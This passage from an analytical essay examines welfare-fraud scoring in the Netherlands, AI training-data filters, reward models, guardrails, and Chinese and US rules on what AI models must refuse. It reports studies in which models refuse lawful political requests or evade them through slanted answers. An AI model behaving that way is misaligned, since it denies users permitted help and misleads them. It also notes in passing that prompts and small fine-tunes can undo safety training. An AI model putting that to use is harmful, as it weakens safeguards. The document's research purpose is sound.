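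The judges noted that the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and warned that this could lead to bias against poor people and migrants. They did not find that it had, and could hardly have tested this without access to the model. SyRI is therefore often a poor example of biased scoring. The ruling shows that a government ran a scoring system that neither the people it scored nor a court could verify.

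### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam designed Smart Check with these failures in mind. The city defined fairness to mean that honest applicants from different groups would be equally likely to be investigated.

This is only one of several reasonable definitions, and they can conflict. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 100 faulty applications in the first and 50 in the second. A model catches 60 percent of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest applicants in each, which satisfies Amsterdam's definition. In the first group it flags 60 people correctly and 90 wrongly, so 40 percent of the flags are right. In the second it flags 30 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only 24 percent are right. A flag is therefore weaker evidence against someone in the second group, which is unfair under another definition. A model that wrongly flags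 any honest applicants can satisfy both definitions only by catching about twice as large a share of the faulty applications in the second group as in the first, which would also be unequal treatment.

In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men. The journalists confirmed this with their own analysis. Since the model had no information about nationality or gender, the differences must have come through other features. Migrants might have had more addresses on file, for example, though the published account doesn't identify the cause.

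The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do. They made the opposite mistakes from the model, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Scrapping the model would therefore bring back a different unfairness, which nobody had measured before this test.

The team then reweighted the training data so that, among past applicants whom investigators had found at fault, those with a non-Western nationality counted for less and those with a Western nationality counted for more. After this, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, at least on the data the city had. But when the city tried it on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports.

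A council representing benefit recipients had opposed the project from early on. In March 2022 it wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The low base rate supports its argument, though less strongly than at a border. About 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. If a model caught 24 of those and also flagged a tenth of the rest, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. The city could fairly answer that more than half of its existing investigations of applications also found no wrongdoing. It had hoped to investigate fewer people, and a good enough model might have made that possible.

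### Is welfare scoring a kind of security?

Welfare investigators can behave much like security officers. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked at the office secretly recorded a male friend's visits. Grumböck won in court, but investigators kept wide powers, and Dutch people call them "toothbrush counters". A fraud score also puts people under suspicion because they resemble others, and they must then produce the paperwork to clear themselves.

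But welfare scoring doesn't count as a security practice under a stricter test, which asks whether officials fear for people's safety. A false claim for childcare benefit costs public money but endangers nobody. Smart Check also looked for errors in applications that people had already submitted, while a border profile concerns what a traveller might do later. Most welfare scoring is better described as administration that borrows methods for identifying suspicious people. It could become what Huysmans calls a domain of insecurity if a government began to administer benefits jointly with policing and border control, but the use of a risk score isn't enough to show that this has happened.

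The difference also affects the evidence, because an investigator can usually find out whether an application contained an error, which gives an auditor something to compare the score with. No such check exists for a traveller whom officials turn away, as with the preventive detention Bigo describes. Welfare audits are therefore good evidence about how scoring goes wrong, and the same faults in past cases and features could affect a border profile. But they can't show how often border profiles are wrong. When a text classifier removes a community's writings, there may be no later fact to check, only a disagreement about what it should have removed.

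### Error, unequal error and intent

Error is the easiest of the three findings to establish, because it requires only a record of what the program flagged and what reviewers later concluded, which the European passenger figures provide. The reviewers may still be wrong, and a full count of errors would also need a sample of the people the program let through.

An auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to in order to establish unequal error. Governments often don't collect this information or don't look at it. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told the newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. A rule against storing sensitive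 data can also leave auditors without the information they need. The Commission's review says that passenger-screening computers delete information about religion and ethnic origin, which protects travellers' privacy but makes it hard to discover whether the criteria disadvantage a religion.

A statistical audit can't establish whether officials intended a disparity. Suppose an audit finds that a model wrongly flags migrants twice as often as citizens. An official who disliked migrants could have picked features to produce that result. Another could have picked the same features because they predicted errors in the past, and a third could have bought the program without asking what was in it. The statistics would be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart would require minutes, emails or testimony from the people who made the choices.

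Amsterdam removed nationality from its first model and paid for bias tests, but the model still produced unequal errors and the city eventually gave the project up. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone there wanted the result. The Dutch tax office, by contrast, put nationality into its model on purpose. This shows that somebody was willing to treat foreigners as riskier, which is worse than an accident, but it doesn't show that the aim was to drive them out of the benefit system, because officials could have believed they were only predicting fraud.

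How officials respond to an audit is better evidence of their intentions than the audit itself. Before the test of May 2022, Amsterdam's staff could honestly say that they didn't know their model treated migrants worse. If they had read the results and put the model into use unchanged, they would have been choosing that treatment, and the decision could have been traced to particular people on a particular date.

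## Tests of AI filters: whose words and views are removed

Researchers often can't check an AI filter's decisions against later events, so they use other comparisons. They ask people whether they would have removed the same text, compare several filters with one another, or change one word in a sentence and see whether the filter's decision changes.

Tests of AI filters can measure three things that people often confuse. In the case of the religious community that rejects technical life extension, a filter could remove *mentions* of the community, so that a model trained on the remaining text rarely names its members. It could remove the community's *arguments*, so that the model can name the community but can't explain why anyone would refuse the treatment. Or the finished model could *act against* the community's values, for instance by steering patients who hold them towards the treatment.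 Hostile newspaper reports would give a model plenty of mentions of the community but none of its arguments, and a model trained on every sermon the community published could still act against its values.

### Before training

Language model developers usually start with an enormous collection of web pages, often from the public archive Common Crawl, and discard part of it before training. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out. Some developers take text only from trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or block whole websites. Others delete any text that contains a forbidden word, or run a classifier trained to recognise abuse.

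For a *quality filter*, another of the eight, developers choose text they consider good, train a classifier on it, and drop documents that differ too much from it. The filter doesn't look for harm directly. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the good text included Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Those users presumably didn't know they were helping set a standard for the rest of the web. Another kind of quality filter uses a small language model to calculate how probable each document is and drops the improbable ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this removes minority dialects and languages with little text online, because the small model was trained on too little of them.

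Research on whose text filters remove goes back at least to 2021, when Jesse Dodge and colleagues documented C4, a training dataset. Google had filtered it with a list of mostly sexual words that carries the name of the picture agency Shutterstock. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dodge's team found that the filtering was associated with fewer terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. The filter also removed text that wasn't pornographic, including writing by queer people and sex educators.

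Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on documents from Common Crawl. They picked out sentences naming people listed in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, and grouped these people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of sentences that four of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
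|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to upvoted web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list removed sentences naming women at nearly twice the rate of sentences naming men. The quality filters removed far more sentences overall, and removed those naming men more often than those naming women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of most of the harm filters but not of the two filters that removed the most text. Their test also covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it is weak evidence of how filters treat ordinary people's own writing.

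Outsiders can rarely repeat such a test on the filters that companies use. The technical reports for ten of the models in the survey, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering for harm. Google's report on its Gemma model mentioned rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" but gave few details. A community could not have learned from these reports that its pages had been filtered out.

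### Human ratings

A language model trained only on web text will continue whatever a user types. Developers turn it into an assistant partly by collecting human ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. This stage discourages some answers but doesn't delete text. The developer writes the raters' instructions, but the scores also depend on who the raters are and which language model the developer builds the reward model from.

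The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the answers' scores. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 percent a gentle one. The best fit gives the blunt answer a score about 0.4 higher. Training then multiplies the language model's original chance of giving each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the chances to add up to one. The developer sets β, and a larger value lets the model move further from its original behaviour. If both answers start out equally likely, a β of 1 reproduces the raters' split, while a β of 10 produces the blunt answer about 98 percent of the time. A technical setting can therefore almost eliminate an answer that two in five raters preferred, even though nobody objected to it.

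People disagree about what they want from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of a dispute, and a few wanted unpopular opinions they thought others were suppressing.

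About 11 percent of respondents brought up guardrails. Of those, 65 percent wanted them, 23 percent objected, and the rest had mixed feelings. One person described an AI model refusing to help someone rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Many respondents also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that a choice between two answers can't record.

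These percentages are rough. The respondents were English-speaking online workers. Each wrote about 40 words, so someone who didn't mention a value may still hold it. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. But the survey is good evidence that a single score has to leave out many preferences.

Other researchers have studied whose preferences the score favours. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues turned American opinion polls into OpinionQA, a set of questions for comparing language models with 60 groups of people. Later work found that models' answers to such questions can change with the wording or layout of the prompt, and that models sometimes refuse to answer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, avoided these problems by having seven publicly available reward models score every possible answer to each poll question. Elle converted the scores into percentages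 and compared them with the percentage of each group that had chosen each answer.

The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less closely. Telling a reward model which group to represent didn't correct this. A poor match suggests that a group's answers would score lower, but it doesn't mean that a model trained with these scores would refuse to explain the group's view.

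Some of the bias in reward models comes from the language models they are built on rather than from human raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models that developers had built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. In earlier work, Christian had two such models score one-word answers to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human ratings. The new study found similar differences across the ten models and traced them to the original language models, before any rater was involved, so it would be hard to name anyone who decided that freedom should count for more in one of them.

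Communities also differ in what they value. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and asked language models which ones the community had rated highly. Guessing between a highly rated comment and an ordinary one would be right half the time. The best general model, prompted but not trained on these communities, was right 62 percent of the time. A small model trained on each community's own comments reached 74 percent. With simple prompts, the general models missed more than 80 percent of the highly rated comments, often because they didn't recognise inside references, casual humour or personal experience.

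Politeness did not predict the communities' preferences either, and choosing the less toxic comment gave worse results than guessing. Goyal and colleagues cite similar difficulties in *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests models on the preferences of 6,919 communities. Their own data come from 2016 and 2017, and upvotes measure popularity more than considered judgement. The general models they tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, so current ones may do better. Still, a developer who had asked one of these models to choose which comments to keep would have discarded most of the ones the communities liked.

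### Filters and guardrails on the same sentences

The makers of a guardrail choose which categories of text count as unsafe. Meta based the 14 categories of its Llama-Guard on its own usage policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists nine categories for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The team used other Qwen models to label most of the training examples, with a small set of human labels as a reference. It also used the finished guardrail to give feedback when training a language model, so the same categories can affect both what a model learns to say and what a later check lets through. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the people most affected rarely take part in these decisions.

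Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested pretraining filters and guardrails on the same text. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, split them into sentences, and looked for words that identify gender or region of origin. They ran four pretraining filters: the Shutterstock list, a list of slurs called Hatebase, and two classifiers for abusive language, Dolma and HateBERT. They then ran three guardrails, Llama-Guard, Qwen3Guard and the academic MD-Judge, on the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged and on 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents.

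The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
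| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guardrails and the Shutterstock list flagged mentions of transgender people more often than those of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than those of men. The other three filters showed little difference or the reverse pattern, so the study's figures do not fully support its conclusion that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Qwen3Guard's rates include text it labelled "controversial", which a company could choose to let through.

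Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates in the table only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so Llama-Guard's 38 percent does not mean that it blocks 38 percent of everything written about transgender people. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail marked only between 1.5 and 4.2 percent as unsafe. If each sentence in the table had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100 percent, but for cisgender mentions they add up to about 77. Some other sentences may have got into the comparison, or the cut-offs may have changed between steps.

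Two linguistics students on internships then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters had flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails had flagged. Dolma flagged one sentence that described how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it, and Qwen3Guard labeled the same sentence controversial under "Unethical Acts".

These figures probably overstate how often the systems are wrong. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and those are likely to be the harder cases. The students also used a different standard from the guardrails. They weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, whereas each guardrail classified the sentence as a safe or unsafe user message.

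The students agreed with each other on 85 percent of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance, because both said "keep" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, a moderate score on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is enough to show that these two readers would have removed much less than the machines, but readers from other backgrounds might judge the sentences differently.

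The guardrails didn't agree much with one another either. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, and Llama-Guard's kappa with each of them was about half that. A company's choice of guardrail therefore partly determines what users can say to its AI product.

### The group or the words around it

The higher rates for transgender people could arise because a guardrail reacts to the word "transgender" itself or to other words that often appear in the same sentence. The second explanation is plausible because the Shutterstock list, which contains sexual vocabulary, matched 77 percent of the transgender mentions in the sample but 49 percent of the cisgender ones. A guardrail that reacted only to those sexual words would show the same gap.

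The results for world regions are similar. Llama-Guard flagged 96 percent of the sentences that mentioned Central America and 6.5 percent of those that mentioned Western Europe. The Shutterstock list matched 99 percent of the Central American sentences, while the list of slurs matched almost none. Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as geographical bias. A simpler explanation is that many of the Central American sentences came from pornographic advertisements, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

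*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) describes a test that separates the two explanations. It fills 421 sentence patterns from HateCheck, a test set for hate-speech detectors, with the names of seven groups in turn, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the group named. When only the group name varied, most of the differences in wrongful flagging disappeared. The remaining differences came from reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some groups have adopted for themselves. The classifiers still caught real abuse of some groups better than abuse of others.

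This weakens the claim that AI filters target particular groups as such, but the groups may still lose something. If most web text that mentions a group is pornographic and a filter removes it, a model may learn less about the group but also fewer insulting associations. If the filter removes the way members of the group talk to each other, the model learns about them from what outsiders write instead. HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial, so the Common Crawl study remains better evidence of how much real text filters remove.

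### Political views

Most of this evidence concerns mentions rather than arguments. Stranisci and colleagues leave religions and political beliefs for future work, but some of their results bear on arguments. The students marked 54 sentences as worth keeping because they expressed a political viewpoint. One of these accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners to gain voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the pretraining filters did.

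The 54 sentences don't show that guardrails favour one side. Showing that would take pairs of sentences that argue for opposite positions in the same style, much like HateCheck's patterns. For example, a tester could write matched essays for and against life extension and count how many of each the guardrails let through. None of these studies has done this for a whole value system.

Qwen3Guard raises a more specific concern because it has a "Politically Sensitive Topics" category, which accounted for 23 percent of its unsafe verdicts on the sentences that no filter had flagged. The Qwen Team defines the category narrowly, as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. A guardrail that followed this definition would not flag honest political argument.

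In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested several guardrails on 665 prompts, most of them written by Taiwanese internet users. In its strict mode, which treats "controversial" text as unsafe, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, in the voice of Taiwan's president, that covered what the war meant for Taiwan's security.

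Chu and colleagues were promoting a rival guardrail, which they had trained on similar Taiwanese text, and their own annotators decided what was harmless. Twenty-one errors are also a small number, and the looser mode made about a third as many. But the result shows how a narrowly defined category can be applied more broadly. The Qwen Team produced the "controversial" label by training stricter and more permissive versions of the classifier and marking the text that the versions classified differently. A prompt about Taiwan's president could therefore get the label without anyone deciding that it should.

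### Refusing to help

The closest test of whether models act against a value system concerns political activity. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful politics. The requests were for help expressing an opinion or organising people, either in support of the government or against it. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

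Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, but 24 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in an invented place. The Chinese model Kimi gave a user a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels. American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, so sensitivity to requests about China isn't unique to Chinese developers.

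The purpose of a request mattered more than which side it took. The Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in *support* of the government, compared with 42 percent of requests that only criticised it. A filter aimed only at disliked values would have let the government's supporters organise. The pattern looks more like what political scientists have found in Chinese censorship, which tends to tolerate complaints more than collective action.

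The models could usually distinguish the two kinds of request. In a separate test, three of them were right 95 percent of the time when identifying criticism that involved no organising, so confusion doesn't explain all their refusals of criticism. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because letting forbidden content through would have worse consequences for them. But their experiment can't show whether the refusals came from this incentive, the training text or general safety training.

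Refusing to help someone is different from acting against them. The user who wanted a petition can still write it herself. A model that secretly weakened the petition or reported her to the police would leave her worse off, but Liu and colleagues did not test for either behavior.

Slanted answers come closer to acting against a user. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23 percent of the answers evaded the request without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that process images and text. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports models that never refused but slanted their answers heavily, so a test that only counts refusals would give them a perfect score. It also found that AI judges detected political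 slant two to three times as often as people did, which is a reason to check such results by hand.

It is also unclear how much a model's behaviour depends on which arguments it has read. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments on text about AI itself. When favourable examples were added to the training data, also removing existing discussion of AI made little further difference. A religious community's writings might have a larger effect on how a model treats its members, but finding out would require a separate experiment.

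## Written rules: who decides what AI systems must refuse

Tests and statistical audits show what a filter does but rarely why. The documents behind the filters have authors and dates, so they can help settle who decided what to filter. They also show whether the authors named a threat, set a technical test, or did both.

### China's 31 risks

Two Chinese documents set out the tests in unusual detail. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, issued the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies were to assess themselves against it when they registered a chatbot or similar service with the authorities. The second, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard based on the first and took effect in November 2025. Both list 31 risks in five groups. The table gives the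 minimum number of keywords and test questions a company should prepare for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Example | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination on the basis of beliefs | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets | no minimum | 20 |
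| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Infringing privacy | no minimum | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | no minimum | 20 |

The company's keyword library should contain at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500, so the company chooses most of the list itself. It also writes at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out forbidden content and tests its model on 1,000 of them, picked at random. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

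A model that refused everything would pass this test, so another test covers refusals. The company writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". In a random sample of 300 from each set, the model should refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

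The rules also cover training data. Before collecting text from a source, which can be a whole website, the developer checks a sample. If more than 5 percent of it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the developer may not use the source. If 600 of a forum's 10,000 posts are forbidden, for example, the developer must also leave out the other 9,400, whatever they are about. The developer screens text from acceptable sources with keyword filters, classifiers or manual checks before training. The 2024 document also barred training on information that Chinese rules already blocked, which extended existing censorship to AI models.

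These documents combine named threats with technical tests. In Copenhagen terms, the socialist system is a referent object, and people who incite others to overthrow it are a threat to it. But the threat appears in an appendix that engineers use as a checklist, and nobody has to persuade an audience that it is real. The duties are permanent and do not suspend ordinary rules. A Copenhagen scholar could probably find earlier speeches in which Chinese leaders declared these dangers. The standard would then be another routine that rests on old declarations, at least for the first group of risks. Such a speech would be harder to find for the rules on trade secrets.

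The invented religious community that rejects technical life extension would have some protection, because discrimination based on beliefs is a forbidden category. But for medical services, the listed risks include content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". A medical chatbot that repeated the community's teaching could therefore fail the test, although the drafters probably never had such a community in mind.

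DeepSeek, Baidu and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the 2025 version of the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies then write their own keywords and questions. Under the 2024 document, they could also carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. This resembles Bigo's account of policing, in which professionals from rival organisations decide together what counts as dangerous.

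Some of the figures are less binding than they look. In the 2024 document, the size of the keyword library was a recommendation, and a company that fell short could still be found compliant overall. The 2025 document moved the library, the question banks and the refusal percentages to an appendix "for reference" but kept the 90 percent pass rate in the main text. Companies also gained some discretion over when to act against users. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending anyone who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. Now each company sets and announces its own limit.

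### An "existential threat to reliable AI"

In the United States, President Donald Trump declared a threat before officials wrote the tests. In July 2025, he signed an order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies built into AI models and "an existential threat to reliable AI". It defines DEI to include the use of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism.

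Here the president applied the Copenhagen School's own vocabulary to a set of human ideas. This is the closest these documents come to declaring the exclusion of a rival value system, but it fits the Copenhagen theory badly in two ways. The thing under threat is the reliability of a product rather than the survival of a nation, and the measures are contract terms. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

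Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model that explains critical race theory to someone who asks about it would therefore seem to comply. A vendor can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives it.

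The order's supporters can also point to the first of its three examples, in which an image model inaccurately changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Even someone who supports DEI can think that a history teacher needs accurate images. The second example concerns unequal treatment: a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The third concerns a value judgment, that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order's definition of DEI also goes well beyond inaccuracy, because it treats the presence of certain concepts as part of the problem. An official who relied on that definition would reject more models than one who relied on the two principles.

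The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report violations. An agency that wants more can ask which outputs the vendor's filters restrict, whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy any other government, and how the model did on bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics.

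Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance sets no pass rate, so each agency has to judge whether a model is neutral enough. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to put it into contracts for AI. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) notes that this draft again named DEI as an ideological dogma. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a revised draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will,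 2026) reported in August that the "unbiased AI principles" were among the points in dispute.

GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. But the government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", bias, safety and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The clause also overrides a contractor's own policies and terms of service where they conflict with it (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking.

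The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. In a memo on 20 October, its head of contracting policy told acquisition leaders that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them template contract language they can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Contract wording may therefore differ noticeably between agencies.

This history resembles the first of Bourbeau's two sequences, in which a declaration sets a course and routines then entrench it. It also shows how a policy's original target can disappear from its written rules. Someone who read only GSA's final clause would not learn that the policy began as an attack on DEI, or which content the government regards as ideological. A later administration could use the same clause to test for a different ideology without declaring anything. However, the companies' objections seem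 to have weakened the clause. They could object because GSA published its drafts and asked for comments, which the operators of a secret watchlist do not do.

### What company rules are for

Much of what AI models refuse depends on documents that companies write for themselves. A developer's acceptable use policy separates permitted uses from forbidden ones, and engineers can turn such a policy into a classifier, as Meta did with Llama-Guard. Alibaba's guardrail, Qwen3Guard, has a category for politically sensitive topics. Neither company needed to declare an enemy to write its list of categories. Alibaba helped draft the Chinese standard, which may help explain why Qwen3Guard has the political category, but neither the standard nor the Qwen team's report shows that it does.

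These rules might matter more for a company's image than for what they stop. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue this in *Security practices in AI development*, applying Bigo's idea of (in)securitization to AI companies. They start from the technical claim that the usual methods cannot guarantee a safe model. Human ratings are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, a reward model can learn the wrong thing from them, and a general-purpose model has more harmful capabilities than anyone could list.

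Testing can't close the gap either. In *red teaming*, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that developers can correct it. Spelda and Stritecky compare this with testing ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion paths. Testers can try only a sample, so their conclusion about the rest is a prediction. Attackers have found prompts that get around a model's training, and further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo its effects. Spelda and Stritecky also cite a proof that filtering a model's outputs is undecidable, meaning no program can judge every possible output correctly.

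Governments and the public nevertheless want assurance. Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies fill the gap with routines of rating, testing and reporting, which manage people's unease and make claims of safety acceptable. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI then announce research programmes to deal with the remaining problems. These announcements are speech acts, but the companies, unlike the minister, are asking the audience to be less afraid. In 2023 President Joe Biden's executive order on AI gave red teaming a role in finding dangerous capabilities. Spelda and Stritecky interpret this as a sign that the routines had changed what counted as AI safety. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

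The technical claim is sound, but it isn't enough to support the argument, because a method with no guarantee can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose each attempt to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions succeeds 5 percent of the time. A person who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If a better classifier cuts the success rate to 0.5 percent, that chance falls to about 10 percent. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite evidence that classifiers can make such attacks harder.

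Spelda and Stritecky's claim about the routines' purpose is harder to establish. They collected no new data and rely on company announcements and other people's research. Biden's order may have included red teaming because companies had made it look sufficient, or because officials knew of nothing better. Records of what companies did with test results would help show which explanation is right. If a company delayed or changed products after bad results, its tests did more than reassure people. Spelda and Stritecky's account would look much stronger if the company released every model on schedule whatever the testers found.

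The case also differs from Bigo's in who comes under suspicion. Border police reassure the public by looking for dangerous strangers, whereas an AI company has to reassure people about its own product. This need not exclude anybody, but Spelda and Stritecky link it to exclusion because the people who rate and test models represent only some social groups, which leaves the others with little influence over what counts as safe. As a partial remedy, they propose smaller models for particular tasks, such as matching candidates with jobs, because developers could more easily involve the people affected.

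### Weapons and values

A rule against helping people make nerve gas is a poor example of excluding a value system. A pacifist and a nationalist who ask for the recipe get the same refusal, and both can still use the model to argue for what they believe. The 2024 Chinese document warns companies about malware and about biological and chemical weapons, and someone could support that warning while rejecting everything in it about socialist values.

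One way to tell such rules apart is to keep the request the same and change only the values behind it. The ban on nerve gas applies whoever asks. Under the Chinese category of content that harms "the national image", a critic's essay is blocked while a patriot's is allowed. The US ban on favouring DEI is harder to classify, because its general wording covers every ideology but the order gives only one as an example.

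A rule can pass this test and still do harm. A ban on helping anyone organise a petition would treat a government's supporters and opponents alike, but it would hurt the opponents more, since the supporters already have what they want. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models often refused to help organise people, even in support of the government. The ban on nerve gas also puts a sect that believes in mass killing at a real disadvantage, but people with almost any other values have reason to accept the ban, and the sect could still describe its beliefs.

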